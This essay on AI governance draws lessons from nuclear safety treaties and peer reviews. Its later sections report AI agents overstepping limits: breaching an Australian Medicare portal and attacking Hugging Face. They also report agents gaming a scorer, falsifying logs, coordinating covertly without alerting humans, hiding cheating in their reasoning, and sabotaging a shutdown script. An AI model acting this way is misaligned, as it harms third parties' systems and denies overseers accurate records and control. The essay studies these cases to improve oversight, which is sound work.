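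After the accident, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which invited an IRRS mission in January 2016. The team made 13 recommendations and 13 suggestions, and again criticised the inspectors' lack of free access. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that this time the regulator promised to revise the law, nearly double its inspection staff and send some inspectors to the United States for training. According to the IAEA, inspectors could make unannounced inspections at any time by the follow-up mission in 2020.

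Japan received much the same advice on access in 2007 and 2016, but acted on it only after three meltdowns. In 2016 it also had a new regulator that wanted stronger powers. A government can easily ignore a peer review unless someone inside it is already looking for support, in which case the review can be very useful.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

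A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope.

| | IAEA plant mission | INPO evaluation | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | The IAEA | INPO | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | OpenAI, by agreement with each |
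| Access | Staff, records and work in progress, for about 2.5 weeks | Similar, for about 2 weeks every two years | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Host's control over the report | Can comment on the draft | Report stays confidential | Can require narrow redactions but has no veto | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Who learns the result | The public after 90 days, unless the state objects | The plant, its peers, its insurer and the regulator | The public, apart from redactions | The public, apart from redactions |

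An OSART team sees a plant that has prepared for its visit. Assessors who stay in a company have a big advantage because they can watch an ordinary week, including the days when a deadline is close. This is especially useful in AI because models may behave differently when they are being tested, so evidence from everyday use helps check the test results.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because bank examiners are government officials whom a bank cannot remove. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, which is closer to the gentlemen's agreement that Japanese inspectors relied on. An assessor in that position has to consider whether it will lose access if its report is harsh.

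The AI assessors have much stronger rights to publish than the nuclear industry's reviewers. INPO and WANO do not publish their reviews of individual plants, and a government can keep an OSART report restricted for as long as it likes. Under the terms they announced, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can veto a report, but both can remove parts of it.

### METR's finding on Anthropic's risk report

METR used its freedom to contradict Anthropic within weeks. In its November 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said the company had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. This matters for loss of control because faster research leaves less time to test each model before a more capable one arrives.

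METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR could make this estimate only because it had access to internal data.

Readers cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up too. This concern is reasonable, as publishing the evidence might well have worsened the race between developers. But Anthropic thereby used its power to make "narrow" redactions to withhold evidence central to the case. A possible solution would be to let a government institute or a second assessor read the full version and say publicly whether the evidence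 supports the conclusion.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold its own safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about the present. It is unclear how much METR's work influenced the decision. Still, the company had to take a public position within days, whereas Japan could leave the 2007 report unanswered for years.

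### The dismissals at OpenAI

On-site reviewers depend on employees who are willing to tell them about problems. Japan learned this from a 1999 accident at a fuel factory in Tokaimura that killed two workers. The government then let plant employees report problems directly to the regulator and prohibited discrimination against those who did. By 2007 the regulator had received about 36 reports, which helped reveal that TEPCO had falsified data, a fact that ordinary inspections had missed.

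On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

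OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". That may be right, since a company can have good reasons to discipline someone who mishandles secrets, even by sharing them with a trusted assessor. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to tell.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An OpenAI employee who is unsure what the rules allow now has an obvious reason to tell METR less, or to ask a lawyer first. METR became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors about five weeks later, so this is a practical problem for its work there.

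A clear written rule would help. It could list the few things staff may not tell an assessor, permit everything else, and protect anyone who answers in good faith. OSART reduces the uncertainty by having the plant assign each reviewer a counterpart whose job during the visit is to answer questions. AI companies could do the same, provided that assessors could also talk to people the company had not chosen.

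### Outside auditors and the Illinois law

Embedded assessors work at only two companies so far. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, should bring outside auditors to more companies. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

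The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors should check. That may be manageable, because a good auditor can start by learning how the company works. But an OSART reviewer has to base every recommendation on an international standard, so a plant manager who disagrees has to dispute the standard. An auditor who can check an AI company only against its own procedures could report that staff follow them, even if the procedures are poor.

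Illinois goes further than the Accord by making audits compulsory. Under a law signed in July 2026, large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first American state law to require this in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A developer that dislikes its embedded assessor can let the agreement lapse, but a legally required audit is harder to avoid.

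A yearly audit is frequent by nuclear standards, since INPO visits about every two years. But a reactor changes little between visits, whereas AI developers release several models a year. An auditor who arrives in January might examine safeguards for a model that the company replaces in March. Annual audits therefore look better suited to checking things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, while embedded assessors look better suited to following the models.

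Auditors' independence will depend partly on who selects and pays them. If developers do both, as companies do with their financial auditors, an audit firm that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The IAEA avoids this by choosing its own reviewers. A state could similarly assign auditors from an approved list.

AI companies have not created an equivalent of INPO. They came closest in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Inspecting each other's offices would be much harder, because AI developers compete for the same customers and a rival's engineer could learn a lot of commercially useful information during a two-week review. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing other companies how they ran their reactors.

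The link between assessments and insurance premiums might be easier to copy, because an insurer could charge a company more after a poor assessment without rivals seeing the details. Insurers would need ratings that are comparable across companies, and AI assessors do not yet share a scale like INPO's.

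## Accident notification and emergency assistance

Inspections and peer reviews take place before an accident. After an accident, other countries need to know what has happened and whether radioactive material will reach them. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union told them nothing for nearly three days.

### The delay after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. At about seven on Monday morning, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away. The managers suspected a leak at their own plant and evacuated most of the staff. By the afternoon, Swedish scientists had worked out from the wind and the mix of radioactive elements that the source was probably a Soviet reactor. Swedish diplomats asked about it in Moscow and learned nothing. At nine that evening, about 68 hours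 after the explosion, a Soviet newsreader announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

The delay mattered because some protective measures only work if taken early. Iodine tablets, for example, stop the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, but people need to take them before exposure or within a few hours of it. Polish monitoring stations detected the fallout on the Monday, and Poland relied on its own measurements when it began giving iodine to children the next day. If Moscow had telephoned on the Saturday, Polish doctors would have had more than two extra days.

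Governments adopted two treaties in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Experts had drafted both in about four weeks that summer, largely from existing voluntary IAEA guidelines. The Early Notification Convention took effect in October 1986 and the Assistance Convention on 26 February 1987, according to the University of Oslo's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties to the notification treaty, including Iran, which has not joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

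### What a state must report

Article 1 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, text from the Centre for International Law) limits the duty to notify to accidents that meet two conditions. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, and be one "that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty sets no numerical threshold for significance, so the country that had the accident makes the first judgement.

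The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident lists many more facilities and activities than the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The list includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers reactors on submarines, as well as fuel factories, waste sites, transport and the radioactive sources that hospitals use. It does not include nuclear weapons.

Under Article 2, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that the accident may physically affect. It must say what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. The IAEA must then pass the notice to the other parties, its own member states and any other country at risk. Article 2 sets no deadline in hours, although the IAEA's 1960 rules for the operations it assisted had set a 48-hour limit.

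Article 3 allows states to report other accidents voluntarily. The negotiators relied on it to cover nuclear weapons accidents, which the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared they would report. India thought leaving this reporting voluntary was a serious defect, according to the declarations in Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database. It ratified anyway, citing the five states' "solemn assurances". Italy argued that states should have to report every accident, even one whose effects stay within a single country.

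After the initial notice, a state must provide the eight kinds of data listed in Article 5, from the cause of the accident to the weather forecast. It only has to send what it has at the time, but it must add more as the emergency develops. Article 6 requires it to answer an affected country's questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Under Article 7, every party and the IAEA must have a contact point that is available at all times.

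A country that is not told about an accident has little legal recourse. Article 11 of the Early Notification Convention allows it to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if talks fail, but a party can opt out of both. China, France, India, Iran and Israel have done so.

### How a state asks for help

Under the Assistance Convention, any party that needs help in a nuclear or radiological emergency can ask another party or the IAEA, whether or not the emergency crosses a border, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The requesting state should say what kind of help it needs, or work this out with the helper if it doesn't yet know. The other state must reply promptly, but it is free to refuse or set terms, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*.

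The remaining articles deal with problems that could otherwise hold up a rescue team at the airport:

- The country that asked for help directs the work on its own territory, while the helpers' team leader supervises their staff and equipment (Article 3).
- Both sides keep confidential information secret and use it only for the emergency (Article 6).
- Help can be free or on a reimbursement basis. States deciding whether to charge must consider the needs of developing countries, among other things (Article 7).
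- Helpers are immune from arrest and lawsuits for what they do on duty (Article 8).
- If something goes wrong during the work, the country that asked for help handles any claims against the helpers, except in cases of wilful misconduct (Article 10).

States can opt out of the immunity and claims rules when they join. Parties must tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could lend.

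An early test came in September 1987 in Goiânia, Brazil, where two scavengers took part of a cancer-treatment machine from an abandoned clinic and broke open its capsule of caesium-137. A scrapyard owner admired the powder's blue glow and gave some of the powder to family and friends. No one recognised the danger for about two weeks. Four people died, and doctors found contamination on or in 249 people.

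The caesium did not cross a border, so Brazil would have had no duty to notify anyone. It did ask the IAEA for help, and specialists from several countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, came to treat patients and measure the contamination. Brazil had signed the Assistance Convention but did not ratify it until 1990. It was still eligible for help because, under the treaty, the IAEA responds to requests from any of its member states.

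### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

Japan informed the IAEA within hours of the tsunami in March 2011 but was much slower to provide details. The agency's Director General, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for better information and flew to Tokyo in the first week. A Japanese computer system had been forecasting where the radiation would go, which is the sort of data Article 5 lists. Officials gave the forecasts to the American military on 14 March but did not publish them until 23 March. Other governments had to make their own estimates. The United States told its citizens to stay 80 km from the plant, while Japan had evacuated people within 20 km.

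In April 2011 the plant's owner released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for water that was more radioactive. South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it beforehand. Article 1 left Japan to judge whether the water posed a significant danger to other countries, and the Japanese government did not think it did.

The treaty's worst known failure came in 2017. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. They found almost no other elements from fuel, which suggested that the source was a reprocessing plant and not a reactor. The IAEA asked governments whether anything had happened on their territory. More than 40 replied, and none reported an event that could explain the ruthenium.

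French government scientists calculated that the release probably happened between the Volga and the Urals, in Russia. In 2019 an international team of scientists named the Mayak complex, the site of the 1957 Kyshtym accident, as the most likely source. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, denied that Mayak was the source, although the Russian weather service had measured high levels nearby.

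Even if the ruthenium came from Mayak, Russia could argue, though weakly, that it had no duty to report the release because the amounts that reached the rest of Europe were harmless. The treaty also covers releases that *may* become significant abroad, and nobody at the plant could have been sure where the wind would take the cloud. The French scientists thought that a similar release in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres. But without an admission or an inspection, other governments could not pursue the matter.

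Monitoring stations make it hard to hide a large radioactive release. Swedish stations detected fallout from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident, and stations across Europe detected a 2017 release of ruthenium that nobody ever announced.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how these rules might work for AI. An experimental model, which OpenAI used only internally, was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

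Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account, in which the model ran commands on the portal's server, wrote files to it, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says the model did not access records about individuals.

There is some doubt about whether this was hacking. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that the website's own code directed visitors to a data source that needed no login, so the agent may have simply followed that code. But that analysis came out three days before OpenAI published its fuller account, and running commands and collecting credentials go well beyond reading a page accidentally left open.

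The timeline below comes mainly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last entry is from Bot Mutiny.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
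| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the website has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

OpenAI found the incident only because it was reviewing billions of past runs, a search it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The operators at Chernobyl knew at once that something had gone badly wrong, but nobody at OpenAI knew for the first 54 days that there was anything to report, so a duty to notify would have achieved nothing during that time.

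Australia did not detect the breach itself either. The closest equivalent to Sweden's radiation alarm came from Transluce, a non-profit that became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November. It found that groups of agents, which it linked to OpenAI, had probed the Australian health institute and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was reviewing. Governments could support more monitoring of this kind. Article 8 of the Early Notification Convention is a modest precedent. Under it, the IAEA helps countries without nuclear activities plan radiation monitoring if they border a nuclear state that has not joined the convention.

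### A cross-border release of AI

An AI version of Article 1 should require notice when an AI system gains, or is likely to gain, access to computers in another country without permission. It should also require notice when a model copies itself to a foreign server, even if it has done no damage yet. Requiring notice whenever a system's actions cross a border would be too broad, because AI agents visit foreign websites all day.

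OpenAI's agents reached four Australian systems, and they show how hard it would be to apply even this rule:

- At the Medicare portal, the agent took actions that OpenAI says it had not authorised. This would count.
- At the Victorian health department, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and settings. OpenAI says it is unclear whether the key should have been accessible. This should probably count, since finding a key does not give anyone permission to use it.
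- At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a public mapping tool returned internal settings and logs to the agent. This is a borderline case, because the agent may only have received what the tool gave it.
- At the health institute, the data that agents retrieved seems to have been public, and their attempts to get past the access controls failed. This was a near miss.

OpenAI decided for itself which of these incidents to report. It told the health institute last, on 24 September, explaining that the activity had not met its unpublished disclosure thresholds. Japan made a similar judgement about its radioactive water. The health institute would surely have wanted to know that another organisation's agents had tried to get past its access controls.

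A version of Article 3, which makes notice voluntary, could cover near misses. Companies might use it more if reporting could not be held against them. The Australian government's review of the incident, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, recommends exploring options to support timely reporting. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that these options include reporting near misses and legally protecting companies that disclose them. Military AI would probably also fall under the voluntary article, for the same reason that nuclear weapons did.

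Some incidents fit no category. OpenAI's agents also wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The posts caused no security breach or measurable harm, and OpenAI treated them as a research finding about misalignment. But anyone trying to judge the risk of losing control of AI would want to know that a company's agents had done this and that the company had either not noticed or not stopped them. Other governments could reasonably expect at least a voluntary report.

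A treaty that covered only loss of control would have missed all of these cases. The evidence published so far suggests that OpenAI was not watching the agents closely enough, not that it was unable to shut them down. That is a reason to set the trigger for notification low, since a loss of control might at first look like one more agent misusing a website, whereas a reactor accident is usually obvious to the people in the control room.

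### Who would notify whom

The Early Notification Convention requires the country with jurisdiction or control over the operator to give notice of an accident. OpenAI is an American company, so an equivalent rule for AI would require the United States to notify Australia. The federal government would first have to learn of the incident, so it would need a law requiring companies to report to it. American AI safety laws currently require companies to report incidents to individual state governments.

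Jurisdiction could be less clear when a company based in one country runs its model in a data centre in a second country for a customer in a third. The simplest solution is probably to make the developer's home state mainly responsible for notification, as it can order the company to hand over what it knows. The country with the data centre would also have to report anything it discovers itself.

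Direct notice from the company would usually be faster, and such a treaty need not prevent it. But the Medicare case shows the weakness of relying on it. OpenAI emailed an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they read the email almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in person that month. Marles says Altman did not mention the breach.

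Australia was partly at fault, too. The review calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also finds that the government's procedures, which work well for malicious attacks, were not designed for an incident like this. A contact point of the kind Article 7 requires would have helped with both problems. It needs little more than a telephone number, staff on duty at all hours and a list of officials to alert. The IAEA also tests its contact points with regular exercises to find errors, such as a wrong number, before an emergency.

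### The data that would help

The list in Article 5 carries over to AI better than one might expect.

| Data for a nuclear accident | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the agent acted, which computers it reached and what it did there |
| Facility or activity involved | Which model it was, whether the public could use it, and its task |
| Cause, assumed or established, and likely development | Which safeguard failed, and whether the agent or a copy is still running |
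| Content and size of the release | Files the agent read or wrote, and passwords or keys it took |
| Weather and water forecasts | Other systems that those passwords or keys would open |
| Results of environmental monitoring | The developer's logs, and signs of similar activity on other networks |
| Protective measures | Accounts closed, passwords changed and vulnerabilities repaired |
| Predicted behaviour of the release | Whether anything the agent left behind could act later |

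In its email, OpenAI described the vulnerability and said that the model had read program files and settings and created a small test file. It also said it had found "no evidence" of access to credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved some credentials. The discrepancy is serious because an agency that trusted the email might not have changed the stolen passwords.

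OpenAI meant to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report, according to Bot Mutiny, and the company now accepts that it should have told them earlier what it knew so far. Article 5 avoids this problem because it requires only the data "then available", including an *assumed* cause, with updates to follow. An early notice will sometimes be wrong, but the recipient knows that it is preliminary and can start changing passwords. Australia received OpenAI's account 29 days after the company recorded the incident, and that account still needed correcting.

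The IAEA sends notice of a nuclear accident to all the parties, which does no harm because nobody can use news of a radioactive cloud to make the cloud worse. But everyone who reads a notice about a vulnerable website learns how to attack it. The affected country should therefore get the technical details first, and others should get them once it has repaired the fault.

### Reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU

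The table shows when a first report would have been due if each set of AI rules had applied to the Medicare breach and the clock had started on 12 August. The RAISE Act is not yet in force.

| Rules | Deadline after discovery | Recipient | Due date in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A state office | 15 August |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | 17 August |
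| EU code of practice, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same | 27 August |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 27 August |

OpenAI's email on 10 September would have missed all of these deadlines. But probably none of the rules covered the breach. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's definition is similar. The EU's rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, and it is doubtful whether they extend to an internal model that entered an Australian website.

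The more basic problem is who receives the reports. Australia would not have received any of them. Neither California nor New York has to pass a report on to a foreign government, and California exempts the reports from its public records law. A company could therefore report on time to both states and the EU while the country whose computers its agent had entered knew nothing. Soviet internal reporting also partly worked after Chernobyl, since officials in Moscow knew about the accident within hours, but the Soviet Union did not promptly notify other countries.

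A short amendment could fix this by requiring the home regulator to forward a report immediately to any country the incident may affect. Under proposals for an international AI incident centre, the centre would maintain the necessary list of contacts.

Australia is instead planning its own reporting duty. The government has accepted the review's recommendation to consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that laws from 2027 may require companies to report breaches. The government also plans a new regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This could work well for Australia, where OpenAI has customers and wants to stay on good terms with the government. A small,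 poor country would have much less influence over an American company and would gain more from a treaty.

Penalties also discourage prompt reporting. The review suggests considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. A company that suspects it has committed a crime will consult its lawyers before it sends a preliminary notice. The government could reduce this delay by punishing late reports more severely than the incidents, and by limiting how prosecutors may use what a company discloses in the first few days after an incident.

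### What assistance could mean for AI

A country dealing with a foreign AI system would mostly need information at first. The developer's logs record what the agent tried, in what order and with what result. In the Medicare case, the logs could show whether the agent hacked the portal or followed the website's instructions, but by late September neither OpenAI nor the government had released them. A treaty could require the developer's home state to ensure that such logs are preserved and shared on request. The Assistance Convention's confidentiality rule would be useful here, since the logs may reveal the developer's trade secrets and the weaknesses of the victim's computers.

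An affected government also needs technical staff. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its email, and later offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a $1 billion fund. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also proposed working with the country on how developers and governments should disclose and respond to such incidents. These offers are helpful, but they come from the company that caused the problem. The doctors who went to Goiânia had no connection to the abandoned clinic and no reason to play down what they found. A government in Australia's position would do well to ask another country's AI institute to check the developer's account.

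The nuclear rules on who pays for emergency assistance would need to change for AI. They let a helper charge the country that asked for help, which is reasonable when the helper had no part in the accident. But if an OpenAI system caused harm in Australia, OpenAI should not be able to charge Australia for helping to deal with it.

The immunity rules raise a similar difficulty, since ministers were considering a police referral while OpenAI was offering to help. However, the nuclear treaty gives helpers immunity only for what they do while helping. Under the same rule, an OpenAI engineer who accidentally crashed the Medicare server during repairs would be protected, but the company could still face charges over the original breach.

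Shutting down accounts has no close equivalent in nuclear assistance, but it could be the most important kind of help in a loss of control. If a model copied itself to rented servers in five countries, its developer could not switch off the copies, and the developer's government would have no authority over the servers. That government would have to ask the other five to have the accounts closed, perhaps within minutes. The basic procedure in the nuclear treaty would fit, because a state may request assistance wherever the accident began. But a reply prompt enough for a request to lend a team of doctors could be far too slow for a request to close accounts.

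The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, already gives police forces part of what they would need to respond to a runaway AI system. It requires its members to keep contact points open around the clock and to help each other preserve computer data. But the treaty covers criminal investigations, and a model may escape by accident without anyone committing a crime. Governments could agree in advance that these contact points will also handle runaway AI systems, and large cloud companies could agree on what evidence they need before closing an account. Otherwise, the official who receives the first request will probably have to check whether the law allows it.

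## Where loss of control differs from a reactor accident

The nuclear safety regime rests on assumptions about reactors and their operators. For example, a reactor cannot copy itself, but emergency assistance for AI might mean helping to stop a system that has copied itself abroad. The table lists seven of these assumptions and what relies on each.

| Assumption | Part of the nuclear regime that relies on it |
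|---|---|
| Everyone involved wants to avoid the harm | Treaty duties without penalties |
| The hazard does not respond to being watched | Tests, inspections and safety assessments |
| The hazard is tied to a site | A licence for each plant, and one state responsible for it |
| Operators can shut it down | Prime responsibility on the operator |
| Accidents are survivable and teach lessons | Sharing of operating experience |
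| The technology changes slowly | Proven designs, and a review every three years |
| Civil and military uses can be separated | A treaty that covers only civil power plants |

An incident in July 2026 bears on nearly all of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the models as agents in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

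Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's trials, and agents stuck on these looked for other ways to get a passing score.

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some of them assigned work to the rest. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents got into parts of its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

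Most of the agents seem to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out the right answers by a forbidden method, but they expected the scoring system to check their records and reject those answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

### Accident or misconduct

OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended", which seems right as a description of what its staff wanted, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Several faults that looked minor on their own combined to cause the incident, much as a stuck valve and a few misunderstandings did at Three Mile Island.

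Unlike a reactor valve, an AI agent can recognize that it is breaking a rule. METR found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, explaining "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to join because the activity was malicious. A third, which had itself found some of the stolen passwords, vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it would be manipulation. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

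If 700 people had done this, prosecutors would call it a crime. The agents pursued a goal, got around obstacles and carried on after recognising that they had no permission. Investigators treat a human intruder differently from a burst pipe because of behaviour like this. Whether an AI system can deserve blame is a separate question.

The break-in was therefore an accident for OpenAI that involved something like misconduct by its agents. This combination never arises under the nuclear regimes, because a reactor has no aims and the deception that safeguards inspectors look for comes from a state. An honest AI developer can operate a dishonest system, so a regulator might trust the company's report and still need evidence the company's agents could not have tampered with.

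The incident was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. But OpenAI did not connect the agents to the attack until nine days after the break-in began, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

### A hazard that responds to observation

In some ways an AI model is easier to inspect than a reactor. Its developer can run it thousands of times under different conditions, and current models write out much of their reasoning. The agents in the July attack discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. OpenAI later ran the automatic reviewer from its public products on records of the incident, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous actions.

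The agents did try to deceive the automatic scorer, though. At least 20% of those in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified some entries. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different records, and a regulator would want to know whether they do.

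These agents were reacting to a check that did not exist, whereas radiation is the same whether or not someone has installed a detector.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

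In another OpenAI experiment that year, researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing about it. This is a serious problem for any regime that relies on inspection, because correcting the faults that inspectors find may leave only hidden ones.

The investigation had a related weakness. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, too many for three people to read, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule this out.

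Testing is still worthwhile because bad behaviour in a test reveals a real problem, even if good behaviour proves less. AI evaluators are currently like reactor inspectors who can find cracks but cannot certify the reactor as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the British government's AI institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

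### Sites and off switches

The most capable AI models need large data centres, so for now they, like reactors, run at physical sites. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at once, for reasons METR could not establish. The attack lost all its main coordinators and began to fade.

Their actions were much less confined. They used another organisation's rented computing space as a base and stored files in a user's account on a third company's service. Radioactive fallout also crosses borders, but it cannot cause another release from where it lands.

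A model can also leave its site if the developer publishes it or a thief copies it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that little can be done to stop a model from spreading after an open release, and that users can remove its guardrails cheaply. Regulators can inspect a reactor in the same place for 60 years, but their only chance to act on a published model may be before its release.

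Shutting down a reactor does not immediately make it safe. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6% of what it produced at full power. The three Fukushima reactors that melted down had shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. An AI model has no equivalent of this residual heat, so it stops if its developer cuts the power to every copy.

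OpenAI's response shows how well a shutdown can work and what can delay it. The company halted the cybersecurity test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything using the research model's family. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had since identified. Finding every version took nine days, even within a single company that wanted to find them all. Staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on the company's systems.

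Researchers disagree about whether AI models would resist being switched off. Palisade Research, an American AI safety group, reported in 2025 that o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 trials, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined a similar set-up and argued that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. That explanation is more reassuring about the model's motives than about its reliability, because instructions in ordinary use are often unclear.

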